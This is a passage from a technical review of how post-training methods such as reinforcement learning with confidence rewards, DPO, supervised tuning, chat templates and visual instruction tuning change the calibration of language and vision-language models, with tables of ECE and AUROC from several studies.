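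Wang and colleagues mainly criticize rewards such as RLCR because they can only reinforce confidence values that a model already writes. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. All three models mostly wrote a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns about a confidence value only when it writes it. For a value that the model writes with probability π, the slope of the average reward with respect to that value's logit is

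π × (average reward for that value − average reward overall).

Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and it writes "95%" as its confidence with probability 0.999 and "60%" with probability 0.001. The average Brier penalty is 0.3625 for "95%" and 0.24 for "60%", so the model would score better by writing "60%". But the gradient on the logit for "60%" is only about 0.00012. If the model wrote each value half the time, the gradient would be about 0.031, or about 250 times larger. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses would contain "60%", and the other groups would provide no evidence that it scores better.

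The results of training Qwen3-8B with RLCR fit this account. ECE fell, but the number of different confidence values per question stayed low. From MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. The evidence on separation is less consistent. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC didn't improve during RLCR training, but in their overall mathematics results it was 0.719 for the original model and 0.824 after RLCR.

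Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the confidence targets by the same halfway rule as DCPO. The training set has equal numbers of responses at each target value, so it covers the whole range of confidence. The model learns to state its confidence from every response, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

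| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general reasoning | AUROC, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five methods that reward confidence, and average accuracy rose slightly. This supports the claim that the starting range of confidence values limits what reinforcement learning can do. But CalibSFT also teaches accurate confidence directly, and on its own it did about as well as RLCR on mathematics and better on general reasoning. A control that taught the model to use the full range of values without linking them to correctness would separate the two effects.

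GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute to the remaining overconfidence. Wang and colleagues describe GRPO with this division, and the earlier calculation for forecasts of 70% and 90% also favors 90% under a Brier score. In mathematics, however, the outcome depends on the response rather than being random for the whole group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Running RLCR with and without the division would measure the effect.

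### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

RLVR usually makes models write longer reasoning, which may help them judge their answers. Damani and colleagues cite studies by Yoon and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues, who found that reasoning models can state their confidence more accurately by thinking slowly and examining their own reasoning. Mei and colleagues also found that these models are still overconfident, and that deeper reasoning can make this worse. The RLVR model's modest improvement when it analysed its uncertainty fits the positive findings. Reasoning when answering can therefore help calibration even if the training reward did not.

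Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three ways of training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems:

- Supervised tuning on solutions by a stronger reasoning model, keeping only those with right answers.
- Reinforcement learning with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward.
- On-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities at each token.

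The confidence score at each token is the average of −ln(probability) over the k most likely tokens. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50% each, the score for k = 2 is 0.69. If they have 99% and 1%, it is 2.31, because the unlikely token adds a large term. A higher score means the model's probability is more concentrated on one token. The score can show whether the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but it can't show overconfidence because it isn't a probability.

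The researchers tested whether the model's confidence before any reasoning predicts which problems it will solve by majority vote. They also tested whether its confidence over a completed solution helps to choose among many solutions to the same problem, by taking a majority vote among only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
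|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence tended to be higher on problems it failed to solve. After reasoning, this was the only trained model whose confidence improved the vote among solutions. Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at first, then diverged once the model had settled on an approach. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each solution and counting only the most confident 5% of solutions in the vote raised accuracy to 63.5%.

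The supervised model's confidence during reasoning was the most useful for stopping poor solutions early. On AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence solutions raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using only 30% of the tokens. The reinforcement-learning model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the tokens, but fell back to 22.9% with 30%. The distilled model's confidence was informative early in reasoning but later reversed, leaving wrong solutions with higher confidence than right ones.

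Some of these differences may be noise. Each AIME test has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as MATH-500. The reinforcement-learning model's gain from confident voting was largest on AIME 2025, at 11.4 points, or between three and four problems. Its accuracy also rose on MATH-500, from 83.2% to 86.7%, so the gain probably isn't all chance. Li and colleagues chose which part of each solution to use by looking at AIME 2024, one of the four tests, which could slightly inflate the 63.5%.

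These results are compatible with the fall in AUROC that Ma and colleagues found, because their AUROC pools answers to different questions and so depends partly on whether confidence is lower on hard problems, while the vote compares solutions to a single problem. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model also retained some information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, but the token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities were still far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which usually determines the final answer before the model writes it.

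## Whole text pipelines compared: OLMo 2 and six base–instruct pairs

Experiments on a single stage of training don't show how much that stage matters in a released assistant, which is trained in several stages on different data. The developers of a few open models publish a checkpoint after each stage, so outside researchers can measure calibration after each one. For most other open models, researchers can compare only the base model with the finished instruct model.

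### OLMo 2 after each stage

OLMo 2 has public checkpoints after supervised tuning, DPO and RLVR. Tan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on TriviaQA, with five worked examples in the prompt. A second language model graded each answer as right or wrong, and its grades differed from human ones in one of the 100 cases the researchers checked. The table gives the ECE for three kinds of confidence.

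| Source of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

The last row uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over different meanings. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

Measured by token probabilities, calibration got worse at every stage, but most of the final error was already present after supervised tuning. Tan and colleagues show the base model's calibration only in a diagram, where it is better calibrated than all three later versions. Supervised tuning added more error than DPO did unless the base model's ECE was already above 0.13.

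The other two rows move in the opposite direction. A change in accuracy can't explain this, because it would affect all three rows. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was 14 points above its average token probability after supervised tuning, three points above after DPO and about equal after RLVR. Tan and colleagues suggest that stated confidence is unstable because it depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. Their conclusion that every stage harms calibration holds only for token probabilities.

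Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured a second pipeline with the same three stages. They describe the models only as the Allen Institute for AI's versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which matches the institute's Tulu 3 family. On medical exam questions from MedMCQA, the ECE of the option probabilities was 0.149 after supervised tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. The base version of Llama-3-8B, a close relative, had an ECE of 0.095 on the same dataset.

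DPO added more error than RLVR in both pipelines. RLVR added 0.016 for OLMo 2 and only 0.001 for the Llama model, which is far less than the variation of about 0.01 that Luo and colleagues report for each figure. The effect of RLVR might be larger on tests of mathematics or code than on tests of trivia or medicine.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of a training objective from the effect of its data. The rise at the DPO stage comes from DPO on a particular set of preference pairs, applied to a model that had already been through a specific round of supervised tuning. Repeating the measurement on Olmo 3's checkpoints would have the same limitation.

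### The base model as a reference

If the base model is better calibrated, its probabilities might serve as confidence for the instruct model's answers. Tan and colleagues tested this by having the instruct model write a response and the base model score it. The answers stay the same, so any change in ECE comes from the confidence alone. For OLMo 2 Instruct, they obtained these ECEs:

| Test | Instruct model's probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature fitted with correct answers |
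|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| MMLU | 0.247 | 0.047 | 0.171 |
| WebQuestions | 0.364 | 0.159 | 0.067 |
| SQuAD | 0.446 | 0.213 | 0.059 |
| Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.074 |

The base model's scores almost eliminated the error on TriviaQA but only halved it on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. For Llama 3.1, ECE similarly fell from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on Natural Questions.

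Tan and colleagues' measure of confidence may explain part of the difference. They take the ordinary average of the token probabilities in the response. Suppose a wrong answer is a three-token name with token probabilities of 30%, 95% and 100%. The first is low because the model spread its probability over several names, and the other two are high because the first token almost determines them. The average is 75%, but the probability of the whole name is only 28.5%. On hard questions with many wrong names, this average would be too high even if the base model's distribution over answers were perfectly calibrated.

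This problem doesn't arise on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, and the base model's scores worked well there. But they also worked well on TriviaQA, where answers can have several tokens, so the explanation is incomplete. Sampling the base model's own answers to Natural Questions would show whether the model is miscalibrated on them or only the average is misleading.

Running two models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the instruct model's final internal vectors to the base model's. They trained it on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, without their correct answers. With this map, OLMo 2's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.058 after supervised tuning, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after RLVR. Post-training therefore seems to leave much of the base model's uncertainty in the internal vectors, even when the output probabilities no longer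 reflect it.

Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, instead fits a temperature that brings the instruct model's option probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions. It uses only questions on which both models choose the same option, because the base model can be a misleading reference on the others. Suppose the base model chooses A with 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time, while the instruct model chooses B and is right 60% of the time. Copying the base model's confidence would make the instruct model 20 points underconfident. If this happened on 30% of questions and the instruct model was perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE would be 0.06.

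Disagreements can also distort the temperature. If a question has two options and the base model gives only 30% to the instruct model's choice, raising the temperature brings the instruct model's confidence closer to 50% but never below it. So the best temperature for that question is infinite. Enough questions like this would push the fitted temperature too high for all the others.

DACA reduced the ECE of the three Llama checkpoints on MedMCQA to between 0.046 and 0.060. It also cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 using the base version of Gemma 3 12B, a model from a different developer, as the reference. The reference therefore doesn't have to be the model that the corrected model was trained from. For this reason, the linear map is stronger evidence than DACA's success that an instruct model retains its own earlier calibration.

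Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, looked for where inside the network the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B begin to differ. They converted the internal vector at each layer into probabilities for the options in MMLU questions. When the two versions gave the same answer, these probabilities stayed similar through the intermediate layers, and the main change was higher confidence at the end. When the answers differed, the probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

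This supports DACA's choice of questions, since correcting the final probabilities is appropriate when the two models reach the same answer in much the same way. The newer method, Dual-Align, also uses questions on which the models disagree. For these, it measures how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the models diverge, and fits the temperature to bring the two models' spreads closer together. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was 0.108 without correction, 0.078 with DACA and 0.029 with Dual-Align.

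### Six pairs on MMLU

An instruct model differs from its base model in its prompt as well as its weights. Users normally reach it through a chat template, which marks the parts of the text that come from the user and the parts that come from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing each instruct model with and without its template. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and measured the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU. These are the results for two of the six pairs:

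| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 62.8% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct without template | 68.8% | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct with template | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 67.7% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct without template | 69.8% | 0.240 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct with template | 73.0% | 0.242 |

On average over the six pairs, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points (0.131) and accuracy by 3.7 points. The template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1. The models' confidence must therefore have risen by more than their accuracy.

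Individual models differ widely from these averages. The template accounts for about half of the total increase in ECE in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. In every family, ECE rose about twice as much or more in the smaller model as in the larger one. In Gemma 3, it rose by 0.36 in the 4B model and 0.14 in the 27B model. Accuracy explains part of this difference, because a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its error rate. With the template, the smaller Gemma model was wrong 42% of the time and the larger one 26%, so the smaller one could be more overconfident.

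Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the full results equal a whole number divided by 285, which suggests that the test used only 285 questions, five for each MMLU subject. With ten bins and so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 by chance, so the base models' ECEs, from 0.04 to 0.10, may be mostly noise. This wouldn't weaken the main finding, because chance inflates a small ECE more than a large one. The true effect of post-training could be slightly larger than 13.1 points.

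The results are good evidence that post-training as a whole raised token-probability confidence too far in these models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, but a comparison of base and instruct models can't show which post-training stage caused it.

### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat template also marks who wrote an answer. To test whether this affects confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the instruct model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table gives the average increase in confidence when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

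| Type of confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

Confidence rose in all six models with all three methods, but the size of the increase varied widely. Stated percentages rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

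In this experiment, the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so most of the answers labelled as the model's own were ones it wouldn't have chosen. Since exactly one option is right, the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total averaged 198% to 315% for answers attributed to the assistant and 135% to 243% for those attributed to the user.

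With totals this high, a prompt that lowers confidence everywhere is likely to improve ECE, so the improvement doesn't prove that a model judges a user's answer more carefully. There is some sign that it does, because the models gave a group of wrong answers almost no confidence when the user gave them but up to 60% when they appeared as the assistant's own. Comparing AUROC between the two prompts would test this properly.

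The prompts for stated percentages also differ in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the measured effect combines the answer's position with an explicit statement of who wrote it. The proposed answer is identical in both cases, so the effect still comes from how it is presented.

The effect also appears outside multiple choice. On GSM8K, where answers are open-ended numbers, ECE was higher by 0.080 to 0.142 on average when the answer appeared as the assistant's own. It was also higher on TruthfulQA, on MMLU questions without listed options, and in a test of GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving an answer into the user's message before asking the model to rate it, which requires no retraining.

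They also argue that the results contrast with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answer. But the user's message presents the answer as part of an exam question, not as the user's opinion. A model could have low confidence in an answer in this setting and still agree with a user who insists on it.

### When the instruct model has the lower error

Some comparisons find better calibration after post-training. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.65 in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to 0.28 in the instruct version. The paper attributes the improvement to RLHF, but other stages of post-training may have contributed.

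Higher accuracy could explain the fall in ECE. If the base model was overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 0.65 means that it was right at most 35% of the time. An ECE of 0.28 allows an accuracy of up to 72%. A large gain in mathematical accuracy could therefore have reduced ECE even if confidence didn't change or rose slightly. Cataneo gives neither the accuracies nor the type of confidence behind these two figures, so the cause remains unknown.

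Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe provide a clearer contrary case. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. For confidence based on the probabilities of the candidate answers, ECE rose in all nine comparisons, from an average of 0.049 to 0.132. For stated confidence, it fell in six of the nine. The results for Llama show why the two measures can disagree:

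| Test | Accuracy, base → instruct | Stated confidence, base → instruct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.080 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 | 0.077 → 0.115 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.005 → 0.059 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged about 48% on every test and the instruct model's about 91%, regardless of how difficult the questions were. Post-training improved the ECE of stated confidence on ARC-Easy because 91% is closer than 48% to an accuracy of 82%. On MMLU, the same rise made calibration worse. A lower ECE after post-training can therefore come from average confidence happening to fall closer to accuracy, without the model getting better at judging its answers.

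This also helps reconcile the results with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that the ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.348 to 0.513 for the same pair of Llama models on MMLU. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had selected, which is usually right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, only a quarter of which are right, so consistently stating high confidence increases calibration error much more in their test.

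### Three objectives on the same data

To compare objectives without a change of dataset, *Know When You're Wrong* trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised tuning, GRPO and DPO. Each run lasted 1,600 steps and drew on 5,000 examples per task. The tests measured confidence in two ways. For multiple-choice and other classification questions, it was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, the model first answered, then judged whether its answer was correct, and the confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These are the averages over seven tests:

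| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but ECE fell after both, and AUROC worsened only after DPO. It is fairer to conclude that both methods reduced the original error much less than supervised tuning did.

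The researchers attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. That doesn't explain the results on TriviaQA without supporting documents, where accuracy hardly changed but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and to 0.172 with DPO. The paper's results for ten equal groups of answers, sorted by confidence, show that DPO made the model less overconfident. Average confidence fell from about 72% to about 53%, while accuracy only moved from 54% to about 53%.

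Even so, the DPO model was far from calibrated, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 100%. In the fourth-lowest of the ten groups, average confidence was 0%, but 27% of the answers were right. In the sixth-lowest, average confidence was 100%, but only 62% were right. These errors cancelled in the overall average but not in ECE. After supervised tuning, average confidence was 31% in the fourth-lowest group, where 23% of the answers were right, and 64% in the sixth-lowest, where 64% were right.

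The training data included the self-evaluation questions used in the test. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers mixed right and wrong answers and trained the model to say which were correct. Cross-entropy on this yes-or-no question is a proper loss for the same confidence they later measured. GRPO instead used a right-or-wrong reward, which favours full confidence in the more likely verdict. This explains the extreme values well, but it means the result isn't evidence about supervised tuning on answers alone.

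All seven tests also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair carries over to other subjects. The DPO run had a further disadvantage because the rejected response for mathematics and trivia was an empty string. Those pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer to no answer, rather than to a wrong one.

The starting model also matters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning and was very overconfident, so supervised tuning had a large error to correct. Zhu and colleagues started from a base model, and calibration generally got worse. To measure what each objective does to a calibrated model, researchers would need to repeat the three runs starting from Qwen3-4B's base version, without the self-evaluation questions.

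The repair made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look something up. In the test, the model retrieved documents for a TriviaQA question only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval from 25.0% to only 30.6% in the original model, because few of its confidence values lay between the two. In the supervised model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%. With a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and gained 18.8 points of accuracy, compared with 19.8 points when it retrieved them for every question.

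## Adding vision: from CLIP to LLaVA

The LLaVA models take their image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP can also classify images without a language model, so researchers can measure its calibration before anyone builds a VLM from it.

### CLIP's loss and its temperature

CLIP consists of two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. During training, it compares each image in a batch with all the captions in that batch. Write s for the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The probability that caption j belongs to image i is then

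P(j | i) = e^(τ sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(τ sᵢₖ).

The loss is the average of the cross-entropy for matching each image to its caption and the cross-entropy for matching each caption to its image. To classify a new image, a user writes a text such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and applies the same formula. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

The multiplier τ is the inverse of a temperature and sets how sharp the probabilities are. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 to "a photo of a cat". The probability of "dog" is 57% if τ is 10, 82% if it is 50 and 95% if it is 100.

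CLIP learns τ together with its weights. For one image, the slope of the loss with respect to τ is

(average similarity under the model's own probabilities) − (similarity of the right caption).

If the model is overconfident, the right captions are less similar to their images than its probabilities imply. The slope is then positive on average, so training lowers τ. Learning τ works like temperature scaling during training. The standard CLIP model has a τ of 100, the highest value its developers allowed, so the loss may have favoured an even higher one.

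This is a reason to expect good calibration when CLIP matches captions, but class names are not ordinary captions. Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP as a classifier on 11 datasets, including cars, flowers, textures and satellite images. They split each dataset's classes in half, and the average ECE was 0.036 on one half and 0.046 on the other. ECE was 0.019 on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects, and 0.083 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

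### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task without changing the weights of either encoder. In a method called CoOp, developers replace the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors and train these with cross-entropy, here on 16 labelled images per class. KgCoOp adds a penalty that keeps the text encoder's output close to its output for the original words. Wang and colleagues tuned on one half of the classes and tested on both halves:

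| Method | Accuracy, tuned classes | ECE, tuned classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 69.5% | 0.036 | 74.3% | 0.046 |
| CoOp | 83.0% | 0.031 | 61.7% | 0.146 |
| KgCoOp | 82.3% | 0.058 | 72.2% | 0.045 |

CoOp left the model overconfident on new classes, and KgCoOp left it underconfident on the tuned ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute both results to textual divergence, which is how far apart the text vectors of the classes are. Cross-entropy pushes the text vectors of wrong classes away from each image. The image vectors are fixed, so the text vectors spread out. Because all class names share the learned prompt, the vectors of new classes spread out too. This widens the gap between the highest logit and the others, which raises confidence on every class. Accuracy also rises on the tuned classes, so calibration there stays good. KgCoOp prevents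 most of the spreading, so confidence rises less than accuracy does.

The averages suggest that lost accuracy contributes more to miscalibration on new classes than higher confidence does. CoOp's average confidence there was at most 61.7 + 14.6 = 76.3%, and the untuned model's was at least 74.3 − 4.6 = 69.7%. Confidence therefore rose by at most 6.6 points, while accuracy fell by 12.6. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy on new classes as nearly unchanged, which doesn't fit their averages. Their remedy keeps the text vectors of other nouns, taken from a dictionary database, close to their original positions during tuning. With it, ECE on new classes fell from 0.146 to 0.065, but accuracy also recovered by about ten points, which again suggests that lost accuracy matters more.

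In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) describe a more general pattern of underconfidence on tuned classes and overconfidence on new ones. They attribute this pattern to the margin between the two highest logits, which shrinks on tuned classes and grows on new ones. For CoOp, they report an average ECE of 0.064 on tuned classes and 0.125 on new ones.

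The figure for tuned classes is twice as high as in the earlier study, largely because of one dataset of aircraft models, where ECE was 0.257. Without it, the average would be 0.044. The model was right about 35% of the time on the tuned aircraft classes, so if the error were all underconfidence, its average confidence would be below 10%. That is unlikely after training with cross-entropy, so the aircraft error is probably overconfidence. The evidence for underconfidence on tuned classes is better for KgCoOp, where both studies found an ECE of about 0.06.

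Textual divergence also can't explain every case. Wang and colleagues tested two methods that adjust CLIP's image side instead of its text side, and average ECE over four datasets was again higher on new classes (0.070 and 0.067) than on the classes used for tuning (0.050 and 0.042).

### What LLaVA takes from CLIP

A generative VLM uses CLIP's image vectors but not its probabilities. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, similarities or τ. Its connector passes the image vectors to the language model, and confidence comes from that model's token probabilities, so CLIP's good calibration doesn't carry over automatically.

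The encoder limits the visual information that reaches the language model. If it produces almost the same vectors for a 3 and an 8 on a distant sign, the language model can't distinguish them. A calibrated VLM would then divide its probability between the two digits.

Developers first train LLaVA-1.5's connector on 558,000 image-text pairs. The language model, Vicuna, stays frozen during this stage, so the way it turns an input into probabilities doesn't change. Visual instruction tuning then updates Vicuna's weights on 665,000 examples. This stage lasts only one epoch, so LLaVA should be less affected by the repeated fitting that raised LLaMA's ECE when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca.

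### From underconfidence to overconfidence

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured calibration before and after visual instruction tuning. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, and compared Alibaba's Qwen-VL with its chat version. They measured token-probability confidence on multiple-choice questions about images. These are the results on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning:

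| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference in points | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, connector only | 54.2% | 44.8% | −9.4 | 0.118 |
| LLaVA-7B, after instruction tuning | 74.1% | 75.7% | +1.6 | 0.075 |
| LLaVA-13B, connector only | 63.6% | 42.3% | −21.3 | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-13B, after instruction tuning | 74.1% | 83.6% | +9.5 | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.2% | 60.4% | −13.8 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 76.2% | 75.5% | −0.7 | 0.079 |

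ECE fell in all three pairs. For LLaVA-13B, it fell because the model went from being 21 points underconfident to being nearly ten points overconfident, which is a smaller error. Its confidence rose by 41 points and its accuracy by only about ten. Overconfidence may still be more harmful than underconfidence for a user who relies on the answers.

The full results show the same change of direction across 21 comparisons on seven sets of image questions. Average confidence rose in all 21, including three where accuracy fell. Before instruction tuning, confidence was below accuracy in 19 comparisons, and afterwards it was above accuracy in 17. ECE fell in 12 and rose in nine, and its average fell only from 0.127 to 0.104. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves calibration fairly stable, which is true of the average size of the error but not of its direction.

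Tuning did the clearest harm on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell from 23.8% to 21.5% while its confidence rose from 23.5% to 41.4%, and its ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.202. Tuning seems to have raised confidence whether or not the model had learned to answer the questions.

Part of the rise may come from the answer format. After connector training, LLaVA-13B's average confidence on MathVerse was 18%. If a question has four options and their probabilities sum to 100%, the highest can't be below 25%. Unless many questions had more options, the model must have given some of its probability to tokens other than the option letters. Liu and colleagues report that the instruction data include about 66,000 examples that ask for an option letter. Learning to reply with a letter would raise confidence even if the model became no surer about the image. Rescaling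 the option probabilities to sum to 100% before comparing the stages would remove this effect.

The Qwen-VL comparison also starts from a later point in training. Liu and colleagues list 1.4 billion pretraining samples and 50 million fine-tuning samples for Qwen-VL, so Qwen-VL had learned far more about images than a LLaVA model in which only the connector had been trained.

Some of the test sets are small. On RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, all six accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions. With so few, chance alone could produce an ECE of around 0.1. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is less noisy because it uses all the answers together. The paper also reports identical accuracies on two datasets for LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B after tuning, which may be a copying error. If so, the mistake is probably in the 7B rows, since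 the 13B model's ECE closely matches its gap between confidence and accuracy on both datasets.

### Overconfidence from the language model

Visual instruction tuning changes the language model's weights, so it could also affect calibration on text. Chen and colleagues compared four VLMs with the language models they came from, using text questions only. These are the results on MMLU:

| Language model → VLM | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
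|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-7B | 37.5% → 42.1% | 58.9% → 64.0% | 0.213 → 0.224 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-13B | 41.4% → 43.1% | 66.7% → 73.9% | 0.253 → 0.308 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat → LLaVA-LLaMA-2 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 66.7% → 63.6% | 0.267 → 0.229 |
| Qwen-7B → Qwen-VL-Chat | 42.4% → 50.0% | 55.0% → 59.9% | 0.134 → 0.099 |

On MMLU, LLaVA-13B was about 31 points overconfident, but Vicuna-13B, the chat model it was built from, was already 25 points overconfident. Most of LLaVA's error on this test therefore came from Vicuna. Average ECE across MMLU and four other text tests was 0.105 before visual training and 0.107 after it, a much smaller change than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured between base and instruct models.

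Individual models changed more than these averages suggest. On OpenBookQA, LLaVA-13B's ECE was 0.177, compared with 0.064 for Vicuna-13B. On the ARC science questions, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-7B had similar ECEs even though Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy was 19 points lower, because its confidence was lower too, by 20.5 points.

These results show that miscalibration on text survives visual training, but not how much of it carries over to questions about images. LLaVA-13B was much less overconfident on MMBench's image questions than on MMLU's text questions. Researchers could measure the carryover by training the same VLM from a base model and from its chat version, then comparing the calibration of the two VLMs. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA from several language models, including LLaMA-2-Chat and three versions of Vicuna, but compared only performance.

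### Confidence in images and in text

To give VLMs the same information as text, Chen and colleagues replaced images with detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Both LLaVA models were much more confident with the descriptions than with the images after connector training, but only slightly more confident after instruction tuning.

The researchers interpret this as greater trust in images. But they report confidence without accuracy, so we can't tell whether the added trust was justified. A written description may also state the answer outright, which would make higher confidence in text reasonable.

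Another test added random noise to pictures of plants and animals, then supplied a written description one sentence at a time. Noise lowered the model's confidence, and each added sentence tended to raise it. The token probabilities therefore respond to the quality of the evidence, but that doesn't make them calibrated. For example, noise could lower a model's confidence by 10 points and its accuracy by 40.

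A vision-language model can answer wrongly because it misreads the image or because it reads the image correctly and then reasons badly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) point out in *VL-Calibration* that a single confidence score mixes these two sources of error.

### How instruction data can teach unsupported claims

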